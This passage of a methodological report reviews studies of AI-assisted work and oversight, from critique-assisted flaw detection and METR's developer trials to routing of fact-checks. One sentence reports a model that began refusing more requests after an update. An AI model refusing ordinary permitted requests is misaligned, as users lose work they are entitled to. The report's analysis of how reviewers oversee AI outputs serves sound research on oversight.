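Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had every mammogram read first without AI and then with it. Three breast radiologists, including two who co-wrote the study, read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Six weeks later they read them all again with an AI system's scores and markings. The share of cancers they recalled for further tests (sensitivity) fell from 81% to 75%. The share of healthy women they correctly did not recall (specificity) rose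 from 67% to 86%, and the average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

The time saving is the easiest result to doubt, since the radiologists had already seen every image when they read it with AI. If a second reading were 5 seconds quicker even without AI, and AI saved only 3, the total would be the 8 seconds found in the study. A group with the opposite order would then have taken 18 seconds with AI and 16 without it, so AI would have seemed to add 2 seconds. Averaging the two differences, −8 and +2, gives the true saving of 3 seconds. An earlier study had found that AI lengthened reading time, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues say they know of no difference in method that would explain the disagreement. Practice might explain it, but they don't discuss that possibility or list the fixed order as a limitation.

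The accuracy results are harder to interpret. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists recalled only 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was in the study set and became more willing to flag images. If this continued into the second session, it counteracted the AI's influence, which was therefore stronger than it appears, but if the readers returned to their normal habits during the six weeks, that influence was weaker than it appears. The researchers set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of ordinary screening, so a return to habit and a pull towards the AI would look the same.

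The individual decisions don't establish the cause either. The readers changed 168 assessments from positive to negative and only 6 the other way. Inconsistency alone would have produced more of a mixture, so something systematic happened between the sessions. AI is the more likely cause of a 19-point jump in specificity when readers can see its verdict, as they could here, but this design can't show how much of the jump it caused. Providing AI assistance for a random half of the mammograms in the first session and for the other half in the second would have taken no more of the radiologists' time.

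Balancing the order does not remove carryover from assisted to unassisted work. If people who have AI first learn something that improves their later unassisted work by λ, their difference is τ − π − λ, and the average over both groups is τ − λ/2. A break between sessions may let them forget, but a flaw that a critique has pointed out is easy to remember, so oversight studies should avoid showing anyone the same answer twice.

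### OpenAI's 2022 critique experiment

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) avoided repeat readings in this way. Its AI models are long obsolete, so its results are weak evidence of what AI critiques can do today, but few later oversight studies have matched the assisted and unassisted conditions so closely.

OpenAI's contractors, called labelers, read a question asking for a summary of one aspect of a text, along with an answer to it. They had to write as many criticisms of the answer as they could. Assisted labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, and could adopt one with a click and edit it. Each question had three answers: one from the model, one that a person wrote in good faith, and one in which the same person had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. Labelers critiqued each answer with and without assistance, which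 made six conditions per question. A different labeler worked on each condition, and none of them had seen the text before.

One labeler read each answer with assistance and another read it without, so differences in the answers can't explain a difference in results between the two conditions. The labelers themselves may still have differed between conditions in ways that affected the results, because Saunders and colleagues do not say that they assigned labelers to conditions at random.

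Assisted labelers found 45% of the planted flaws, and unassisted ones found 27%. This is a better measure than the number of criticisms, which would also rise if labelers accepted whatever the model suggested. To check for that, the people who had planted the flaws judged whether each criticism was valid. The share judged valid barely changed (71% with assistance, 73% without), so the labelers weren't just becoming more credulous. Assisted labelers made 0.96 valid criticisms per answer, against 0.62 without assistance. These figures also mean that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer. A developer who trains a model on these criticisms would get more of both kinds.

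An earlier run varied how many model critiques labelers saw. They wrote 0.74 criticisms per answer with none, 1.06 with four, and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. Luck in who got which condition would not easily explain such a steady rise.

The size of the effect depends on how Saunders and colleagues designed the study. They say they used long passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (word fragments), to get a larger effect. They also told labelers to read only as much of the text as they needed, so labelers could easily miss the relevant part of a long text. Long texts are a reasonable choice for a study of scalable oversight, but the 18-point gain applies to planted flaws in summaries of those texts, and it would probably be smaller for ordinary summaries of short ones.

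They also changed the task from comparing answers to writing criticisms. Comparing answers is closer to what raters do when a developer trains a model on their preferences. An appendix describes the initial attempt, in which labelers compared answers with or without critiques to help them. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement with the model's critiques was small and could have been noise. The team dropped this task because it needed much more effort and labeling to show an effect. They expected writing criticisms to be the easiest task for measuring one.

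Part of the difficulty may have been the answer key, which was the verdict of five unassisted people. If one person picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and people's errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. A true gain of 10 points would then measure as less than 7 against that panel, and detecting it would take more than twice as many judgements as with a perfect key. In practice, people also tend to make the same mistakes, and when a critique corrects a mistake that most of the panel made, the assisted labeler is marked wrong.

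Saunders and colleagues reported all of this, but anyone citing the 45% and 27% should know that the model's critiques made no clear difference on the previous task.

### METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools

The 16 developers in METR's early-2025 trial had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. After they made these estimates, the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the AI-allowed tasks took 19% longer.

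Only one developer did each task, so the two sides contained different tasks, and by chance the AI-allowed ones were somewhat harder. Developers had estimated that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. A gap of this size is well within ordinary luck (p = 0.28). Yet the raw average time was 34% longer with AI allowed, and Becker and colleagues say that the difference between 34% and 19% arises because their main analysis corrects for difficulty. In this report's notation, that analysis is:

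log T = α + τA + δ log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it wasn't. F is the developer's estimate of the time without AI. α sets the general level, δ is how closely actual times follow the estimates, and ε is everything else that affected the time. Fitting the equation to the 246 tasks gives a τ of about 0.17. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed (e^0.17 ≈ 1.19).

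The equation uses the time estimates to adjust for difficulty. If δ is 1, it predicts that a task estimated at two hours will take twice as long as one estimated at one hour under the same condition. If AI is allowed only on the two-hour task and that task takes 2.4 times as long, only the extra 20% counts towards τ. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 roughly applies this correction to the whole trial and gives 1.22. The remaining difference from 1.19 presumably comes from the logarithms, which give very long tasks less weight.

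The estimates also make the result more precise. They had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks done without AI, so they account for about 35% of the variation in those times. If the same is true on the logarithmic scale, 246 tasks with estimates give roughly the same precision as 380 without them.

The developers wrongly expected AI to save 24% of their time, but they could tell long tasks from short ones well enough for the correction to work. It also mattered that they gave their estimates before the coin toss. A developer who already knew she would have to do a task without AI might have raised her estimate. The task would then have looked quick for its supposed difficulty, and the correction would have exaggerated the slowdown from AI.

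### Objections to the METR trial

Several developers said afterwards that the study had led them to use AI more than was productive. Becker and colleagues reply that the slowdown was similar for those who used AI as they normally would. One of their charts shows a larger slowdown among developers who were experimenting or using AI as much as possible, but the study had only 16 developers, so these groups are too small to support either reading firmly.

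Developers also said their tasks were smaller than usual because the instructions asked for pieces of two hours or less. The researchers agree but don't know which way this shifts the result, since small, well-defined tasks suit both AI and experts. The smaller size affects both sides of the comparison equally, so it limits where the result applies but doesn't account for the result.

Some developers thought that AI had tempted them to do more than the task required. Developers overall wrote 47% more code per estimated hour when AI was allowed, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.16). However, those who reported doing extra work slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

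Becker and colleagues raise other problems. Developers chose the order of their tasks after random assignment, so they could have done the no-AI tasks when they were freshest. Nobody reported doing so, but the researchers can't rule it out. A random order would have prevented this but made the work less natural. Developers also left some tasks unfinished, 7 without AI and 6 with it, and those who finished everything had a slowdown of 21%.

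METR paid developers $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. It considered bonuses for finished tasks but feared that developers would split up their work or lower their standards. If hourly pay slowed work by the same proportion with and without AI, the percentage difference would not change. Hourly pay could explain the result only if it slowed people more when they had AI, for example by making them more patient with a tool that wasn't working.

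The 19% is the effect of allowing AI, which is not quite the effect of using it. In the screen recordings the team checked, developers did not prompt AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and they used it 3 times in 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden.

### Random effects for people and items

Most oversight studies collect many judgements from each person and several on each item, and such judgements are not independent. One careless reviewer can account for 100 of the misses. The usual remedy is to add random effects, which are terms that the analyst treats as draws from a wider population. With θ for a person's ability and β for an item's difficulty, as in the Rasch model, a suitable equation is:

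log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − β + (τ + u + v)A

Here τ is the average effect of assistance, u is how much more or less than average assistance helps this person, and v is how much more or less than average it helps on this item. An equation with random effects for both people and items is called a mixed model with crossed random effects.

Many analysts include the terms for people but forget those for items. Suppose a critique raises the catch rate by 20 points when it is right and lowers it by 20 when it is wrong, and the AI's critiques are right on 70% of answers. The average effect is then 8 points. A researcher picks ten answers at random and collects 100 assisted and 100 unassisted judgements on each. If she treats the 2,000 judgements as independent, she will report a typical error of about 2 points. But the number of right critiques among ten answers varies between samples, and each additional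 one changes the average effect by 4 points. This variation alone produces a typical error of about 6 points. Adding reviewers will not reduce it, but using 100 answers instead of ten will bring it below 2 points.

The Copilot trial had one task, writing a web server. Becker and colleagues list its result as a 56% speedup, and their own trial found a slowdown. The two trials differ in many ways, including how well the programmers knew the code, but because the Copilot trial had only one task, we can't tell how much of its speedup was specific to that task.

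Whether to include random effects also depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know only how assistance affected these reviewers on these answers can treat both as fixed. To generalize to other reviewers, the researcher needs random effects for reviewers, and to generalize to other answers, random effects for answers. Saunders and colleagues calculated some of their margins of error by resampling whole passages, which allows for differences between texts. Becker and colleagues tried several methods that allow for differences between developers. Most gave similar margins, and one that resampled developers and then their tasks gave somewhat wider ones.

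### How many judgements a study needs

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For two catch rates p1 and p2, a two-sided 5% significance threshold and independent judgements, the number needed on each side is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 27% to 45%, as in the critique experiment, takes 7.85 × 0.445 / 0.0324, or about 108 judgements per side. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study had a smaller difference, 69.3% against 73.3%, and detecting a real difference of that size takes 7.85 × 0.408 / 0.0016, or about 2,000 judgements per side.

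Repeated judgements raise these figures. If the study randomizes people and each makes m judgements, the researcher multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people. ρ is roughly 0.05 if reviewers' accuracy typically lies 10 percentage points from the average.

| Difference to detect | Independent judgements per side | With 20 per reviewer | With 100 per reviewer |
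|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 45% | 108 | 211 (11 reviewers) | 643 (7 reviewers) |
| 69.3% to 73.3% | 2,004 | 3,908 (196 reviewers) | 11,924 (120 reviewers) |

In the bottom row, giving each reviewer five times as much work reduces the number needed by only 76 per side. The study needs at least about 100 reviewers per side, however much work each one does. If every reviewer works both with and without assistance, general differences in ability cancel out and the study needs far fewer reviewers. The number then depends on how much the gain from assistance varies between them. Repeating items limits precision in a similar way, and a design with several people per item and several items per person has to allow for both. The easiest way to do this is by simulation. The researcher generates data with plausible values for the spread of θ, β, u and v, analyses it as planned, and counts how often the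 analysis detects the effect.

Testing whether assistance helps more on hard tasks than on easy ones takes more data than testing whether it helps overall. If the tasks are split in half by difficulty, the estimate for each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting an 18-point difference between the two gains would therefore take over 400 judgements per side, instead of the 108 needed to detect an overall gain of that size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule of about four times the sample.

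### What the 2026 guidelines ask researchers to report

Kelly and colleagues draw on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering to offer 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

They ask researchers to report the software and random seed used for random assignment, who did it and when, the intended group proportions, and how upcoming assignments were kept hidden. Trials with fewer than 500 participants should randomize in blocks. Researchers should then report how well the groups matched and include a flow diagram of how many people entered, dropped out and reached the analysis.

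The main result should compare people by the condition they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they complied, as METR did for its 19% result. Researchers should also track actual AI use and report the effect among those who complied as a secondary result. For designs with repeated or grouped data, Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report how much individual effects vary, along with the intraclass correlations, which later studies need to calculate their sample sizes. They also ask for checks on whether task order, learning during the study or changes to the AI affected the result.

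They ask for effect sizes in the original units, with 95% confidence intervals and exact p-values. For new claims about the effects of AI, they recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This requires about 1.7 times as many judgements, so 108 becomes roughly 183 and 2,000 becomes 3,400. Neither of this section's main results would meet the stricter threshold. METR's confidence interval of 2% to 39% for its slowdown corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. The published margins for the planted flaws in the critique experiment imply a p-value of about 0.01 if the two groups are independent. The rise in valid criticisms would meet the threshold, with a p-value of about 0.003.

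When there are no earlier results to go on, Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The rise from 27% to 45% is about that large. The 4-point difference in the fact-checking study is under 0.1 standard deviations, and a trial planned for the larger effect would very probably fail to detect it.

Their guidelines assume that researchers randomize people, and they name expertise and familiarity with AI as the traits to block on. An oversight study that randomizes tasks or pairs should report the same details for its items: how many were randomized and how many were lost, how difficult they were in each condition, and how much the effect varied between items.

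## Missing tasks and people in a randomized study

METR randomized every task in its late-2025 experiment on coding tools, but developers selected which tasks to enter before the random draw and, to some extent, which ones to finish after it.

### METR's late-2025 experiment

The experiment began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, including ten of the 16 from METR's early-2025 trial, and produced data on over 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, METR randomly chose which of the developers' own tasks they could do with AI. Between the two trials, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can do a whole programming task from a short instruction.

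| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes a speedup. The 14-point gap between returning and new developers is about what chance would typically produce. Chance explains the change since early 2025 less well, because the move from +19% to −18% is a little over twice the typical error of such a comparison. But that comparison is between 16 developers and the ten who agreed to return, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour in the meantime.

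METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so in conversation. It calls its own data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this way of running a trial as "now unreliable".

The main reason is that developers increasingly refused to work without AI. More of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work unaided. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

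The pay cut probably made this worse. If that developer had submitted such a task and been assigned to do it without AI, he would have worked 18 extra hours, for which METR would have paid $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. METR believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but it bases this on interviews and surveys. Pay and expectations both changed between the trials, so we can't separate their effects using the task times.

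Developers held tasks back even in METR's early-2025 trial, when AI slowed them down on average. One participant wrote in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that they did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work because it was harder to package as a task.

### Tasks withheld before the draw

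When a developer withholds a task before the draw, the comparison between the remaining tasks is still fair. Chance decides which of the submitted tasks get AI, so the selection term is zero among them. What changes is the set of tasks that the result describes. If s is the share of tasks that developers submit, then:

average effect on all tasks = s × (effect on submitted tasks) + (1 − s) × (effect on withheld tasks)

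The trial estimates only the effect on submitted tasks. Suppose developers submit 70% of their tasks, AI shortens those by 4%, and it would have shortened the withheld 30% by 60%. The trial would correctly estimate −4% for the submitted tasks, but the average over all tasks would be 0.7 × (−4%) + 0.3 × (−60%), or about −21%. A larger trial would only estimate the −4% more precisely.

This average counts every task equally. If the withheld tasks take twice as long as the others without AI, AI would save about 30% of the developers' total working time. The missing tasks can also shift the average only so far, because AI can't save more than 100% of the time a task takes. If 30% of tasks are missing and the average change on the rest is −4%, the overall average can't be better than −33%.

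METR's "30% to 50%" is a share of developers, not the share of missing tasks. If 40% of developers each held back a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of tasks would be missing, and the average in the example would be about −10%. METR judges that the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks. Developers who decline to join have the same kind of effect as withheld tasks. The comparison among those who remain is fair, but it provides little evidence about the keenest users of AI.

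METR argues that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup, because the study is missing the tasks and people that developers expected AI to help most. This holds only if developers' expectations correlate with the actual speedup. Developers in the early-2025 trial were wrong about the average effect, but they may still have known which tasks AI would help with more.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) looked for such a pattern in METR's public data. TFD estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample. The estimate was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted, before randomization, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% for the others.

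The difference supports METR's argument, but only weakly. TFD first tried other ways of splitting the tasks, then picked one that produced a larger gap, and gave no margin of error. METR's interval for the new developers is 24 points wide, and a difference between two subsets of tasks is harder to estimate than an overall effect, so a 7-point gap could easily be chance. Tasks on which AI might save an hour also tend to be long, and their length may matter more than the prediction.

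TFD also makes a rough adjustment for selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that AI helps them about as much as it helped the top of the sample, where the developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. This gives an estimated speedup of 20%. TFD acknowledges that the adjustment can't correct for the missing tasks, because nobody has data on them. If many are like the one that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, the tasks in the sample are a poor guide to them.

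AI may change which tasks a developer puts on her list, even if she submits all of them. People with AI take on work they would otherwise not bother with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, the uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the uplift in the value of their work, which lies between the other two. METR suspects that developers in its trials chose a mix of tasks somewhere between what they would choose without AI and what they would choose with it, since they had an even chance of getting AI on each task. Researchers therefore have to say which list they mean by "all tasks."

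### Tasks dropped after the draw

If a developer drops a task after learning that she must do it without AI, only the no-AI side of the comparison changes. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish tasks in the no-AI condition, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If they dropped the tasks that were going worst, the remaining no-AI times are too short, and AI looks less useful than it was.

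A randomized experiment outside programming shows that losing AI can itself make people give up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems and then lost it without warning, while the others worked alone throughout. On three final problems without AI, those who had lost the assistant skipped 20% and solved 57%, compared with 11% skipped and 73% solved among the others. In a second experiment, with 667 people and better controls, the gap in problems solved was smaller (71% against 77%).

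An oversight study in which reviewers alternate between assisted and unassisted answers could have the same problem. Its unassisted scores might be lower than those of reviewers who never had AI, which would exaggerate the benefit of assistance. Excluding skipped answers would hide part of this difference. Assuming the first experiment counted skipped problems as unsolved, the people who had lost AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 82%. That gap is 11 points, compared with 16 when skipped problems are included, because the people who had lost AI skipped more problems.

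A researcher who can't recover the missing outcomes can still work out how much those outcomes could change the result. Suppose reviewers check 100 flawed outputs with a critique and 100 without. They finish all the assisted ones and catch 60 flaws. They abandon 20 of the unassisted ones and catch 48 flaws in the other 80. The catch rate among finished outputs is 60% in both groups, so assistance seems to have no effect.

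Worst-case bounds replace the missing outcomes with the most extreme values. If reviewers would have missed all 20 flaws in the abandoned outputs, the unassisted catch rate is 48% and assistance raises it by 12 points. If they would have caught all 20, the unassisted rate is 68% and assistance lowers it by 8 points. The true difference for these 200 outputs is therefore between −8 and +12 points. Each percentage point of missing outcomes in one arm widens the range by a point, so a study missing 2% can still be informative, while one missing 20% often can't establish whether assistance helps or hurts.

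These bounds don't work well for time, because there is no limit on how long an abandoned task could have taken. Trimming bounds, which economists often call Lee bounds, require the additional assumption that AI may get people to finish tasks they would otherwise abandon but never makes them abandon tasks they would otherwise finish. Suppose developers finish eight of ten tasks without AI, in three hours on average, and all ten with AI, in 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 and 6 hours. Both averages are three hours, but developers would presumably have abandoned two of the ten AI tasks without it, and nobody knows which two.

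Removing the two longest AI times leaves an average of 2.25 hours, a saving of 25%. Removing the two shortest leaves 3.5 hours, an increase of 17%. Apart from chance error, the effect on tasks that developers would finish either way lies between these figures. If people mainly abandon long tasks, the effect is closer to the 25% saving. The method doesn't measure the effect on tasks that people finish only with AI, which may be where AI helps most.

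Equal dropout rates don't guarantee a fair comparison. Reviewers might abandon 10% of the answers both with and without assistance, but give up on the hardest ones when working alone and on those with confusing critiques when assisted.

### Time spent while an agent works

Some of METR's developers said it was hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while the agent was running. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, lets the agent work for 50 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. If the task would have taken her an hour by hand, using AI took 17% longer by the clock but saved two-thirds of her working time. Two developers with the same experience could report opposite effects depending on which time they counted, even if no tasks or people were missing from the study.

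A trial that gives developers one task at a time can also prevent them from benefiting from parallel work. In an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven members of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. The person with the largest estimated speedup was also the only one who usually ran more than two agents at once. This is a correlation among seven people, and an AI model estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The transcripts also leave out tasks that people chose to do without AI, which is the opposite of the trial's gap.

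The finished work can also differ. Some developers in the trial said that code quality, documentation or the number of tests depended on whether they had AI. In those cases, the recorded times cover different amounts of work, even if developers finish every task.

### When people don't follow their assignment

Participants can also stay in the study but not follow their random assignment. Paskov and colleagues, in interviews led by the research organization RAND, distinguish contamination, where people in the control group use AI themselves, from spillovers, where they pick up strategies or results from people who have it. Both are harder to prevent in longer and more realistic studies. Paying participants for good performance makes them behave more as they would at work, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

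In an invented study, reviewers check 200 flawed outputs, 100 randomly assigned to AI assistance and 100 to none. In each hundred, reviewers never use AI on 20 easy outputs, and they catch 18 of those flaws. They always use AI on 10 hard outputs, regardless of the assignment, and catch 3. They follow the assignment on the other 70, catching 49 flaws with AI and 35 without. The real effect of AI on those 70 is therefore a 20 percentage point increase in the share of flaws caught.

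| Comparison | With AI | Without AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By assigned group | 70 of 100 | 56 of 100 | +14 points |
| By actual use | 55 of 90 | 71 of 110 | −3 points |
| Excluding outputs where reviewers ignored the assignment | 52 of 80 | 53 of 90 | +6 points |

Intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, so it measures the effect of offering AI. This effect is smaller than the effect of using AI, but the comparison is fair because nobody can change the random assignment. Comparing by actual use makes AI look harmful because reviewers used it on the hard outputs and ignored it on the easy ones.

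The researcher can also recover the 20 points. Reviewers used AI on 80% of the outputs in one group and 10% in the other, so the draw changed whether they used it on 70% of outputs. It made no difference to the rest, so the whole 14-point difference comes from this 70%. The effect on those outputs is 14 / 0.7 = 20 points, which is called the complier effect. The same calculation turns the 19% slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial into about 25% for tasks on which developers would use AI if allowed and not otherwise.

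The calculation assumes that no reviewer would use AI only if assigned to work without it, and that the draw affects results only through the use of AI. The second assumption fails if reviewers who don't get AI try less hard because they feel disadvantaged. Their reduced effort then counts as a benefit of AI, and dividing by 0.7 makes the error larger.

This is a reason for caution about some of the remedies raised in the RAND-led interviews. One is to monitor the control group and remove people who break the rules. Another is an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI so that researchers can exclude their data. Both give researchers a better record of who used AI, which they need to estimate the complier effect. But the table's bottom row excludes the rule-breakers, and this hides more than two-thirds of the real effect. Preventing rule-breaking avoids this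 problem, and the interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two groups.

### Changing models, uneven skill and no blinding

One interviewee described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, although its name stayed the same. If an update reaches all assisted participants at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result is an average over two systems. If the provider gives different versions to different people at the same time, researchers may not know which system the result describes. Paskov and colleagues recommend that providers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

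People also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in complete novices, but thought the same people might do well after six months of learning. The median study the interviewees discussed had 110 participants, few enough that random assignment could split skilled and unskilled users unevenly between groups. Blocking on experience with AI prevents this. Training participants before the study reduces the differences in skill, but the result then applies to people who have had that training.

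Unlike patients in a drug trial, who may not know whether their pill contains the drug, participants know whether they are using an AI. They may work harder with a tool they believe in, or give up sooner without it. Researchers can still keep graders from knowing which results were produced with AI assistance. Whether the effect of expectations is an error depends on the question. A company that wants to know what will happen if it gives its reviewers AI should include the effect of their enthusiasm, but a researcher who wants to know whether the AI's critiques contain useful information should exclude it.

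### Redesigning the experiment

METR has proposed three other randomized designs. It could run shorter, more intensive studies, possibly with higher pay. It could give developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose their own. It could also randomize by developer, so that each one uses AI for all tasks or for none. In November 2026 it piloted a fourth design, in which everyone does the same task with either an older or a newer AI model.

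| Design | People refuse to join | People hold tasks back | People drop unaided tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive, better paid | Less | Less | Less |
| Fixed tasks, with or without AI | No clear change | Not possible | Still possible |
| Randomizing by developer | More | Less | Still possible |
| Fixed task, older or newer AI | Less | Not possible | No unaided tasks |

Short studies help because people tolerate a few hours without AI more easily than months, and higher pay compensates them for those hours. But developers may behave differently in an intensive session, and it can't include tasks that take weeks. If the researcher chooses a fixed set of tasks, developers can't withhold any, but the researcher's selection can be just as unrepresentative as theirs. Outsiders also won't know the code as well as people who have worked on it for years.

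Randomizing by developer makes refusals more likely, and it can also affect which tasks developers choose. If they choose after learning which group they are in, those with AI may pick work that suits it, and those without may pick work they can manage alone. The comparison is then unfair because the two groups do different tasks. Having all developers list their tasks before they are assigned to groups would fix this, if they stick to the list.

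In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training an AI model. They were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, and counting only active time reduces the problem of what people do while an agent is running. However, the result applies to only one task and doesn't measure how either model compares with no AI.

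A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes another way to avoid unaided work. Researchers would estimate once how long each of about 50 tasks takes a person without AI, then time people using each new model, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model. The estimates replace the control group, so if they are twice the true times, the measured speedup will also be twice its true value. Comparisons between successive models would still be informative, because the same error affects every model's result.

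METR's other recent work has also moved away from unaided control groups. In its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied (METR, 2026). Its November assessment of research at Anthropic drew on internal performance data, surveys and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Neither study can replace a randomized estimate of AI's effect on an individual. METR (2026) wrote in July that comparing researchers with and without AI would be ideal but that the effect is very hard to estimate accurately. It also expects such trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes more and more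 extra effort.

### If professional reviewers refused to work unaided

Professional reviewers who use AI every day could become as reluctant to work without it as METR's developers. A study of oversight would then lose people before random assignment, and it would be harder to tell which way their absence shifts the result. The reviewers who refuse may be those whom critiques help most, or those who rely on the AI and accept its mistakes. In the second case, a study of the remaining reviewers would make assistance look safer than it is.

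Withheld tasks would be a smaller problem in oversight studies than in METR's trials, since the researcher usually supplies the answers to check. The problem would return if reviewers picked their own work from a queue. Secret use of AI would probably be a bigger problem than in METR's trials, because a reviewer can paste an answer into a chatbot in seconds.

Reviewers could also give up on answers they have to check unaided and guess instead. A developer who abandons a bug leaves it unfixed, but a reviewer can click "correct" after a glance, and if half of the answers are correct, half of these guesses will be right. No outcomes will be missing, so the bounds above will not account for the problem. Adding a "skip" button and recording the time spent on each answer would reveal some of this guessing. Researchers can also give a skipped answer to another unaided reviewer, which METR could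 not do because each bug needed fixing only once. However, the reviewers willing to take over skipped answers may be unusually persistent.

Comparing two AI assistants, as in METR's pilot, would avoid the refusals and show which one helps reviewers more. But if both assistants led reviewers to accept the same wrong answers, reviewers would do equally well with either, and the comparison would not reveal that they do better alone.

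## When assistance goes only to selected items

In METR's trials, people's choices determined which tasks were missing. With routing, people usually see only the items on which the AI's confidence is below a cutoff. These items are hard for the AI by design and usually harder than average for people too. CriticGPT's flags similarly helped determine which "flawless" answers contractors saw again.

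Routing improves on the AI alone only if people do better than the AI on the items they get. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, show how the two are related:

gain over AI alone = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

In one test, people were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the 10% of hate-speech items that the system sent them. Across all items, that is a gain of only about 3 points.

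### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The answer key was the majority verdict of three specially trained raters. The AI rater, a version of the now-outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it, so it was always between 0.5 and 1.

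In the first wave of the experiment, 475 paid raters checked all the sentences without AI. Individually they scored 75.1%, against the AI's 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, their majority vote scored 10.8 points higher than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). These sentences are 14.6% of the total, so using the majority vote for them adds 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, to the AI's overall score. This matches the routed system's score of 89.3%.

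The cutoff limits how much any assistance can add. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people checked. The other 125 or so, more than half, were sentences where the AI was confident, so no one checked its verdict. Even perfect raters would have raised the system's accuracy to only 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the cutoffs that gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences, which probably makes 89.3% slightly too high, as they acknowledge. This is not a serious problem here, because a range of cutoffs beat the AI alone and 0.62 worked again with new ratings in a later wave. But those ratings were of the same sentences, so they didn't test the cutoff on new ones.

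### Nine forms of assistance on the hard sentences

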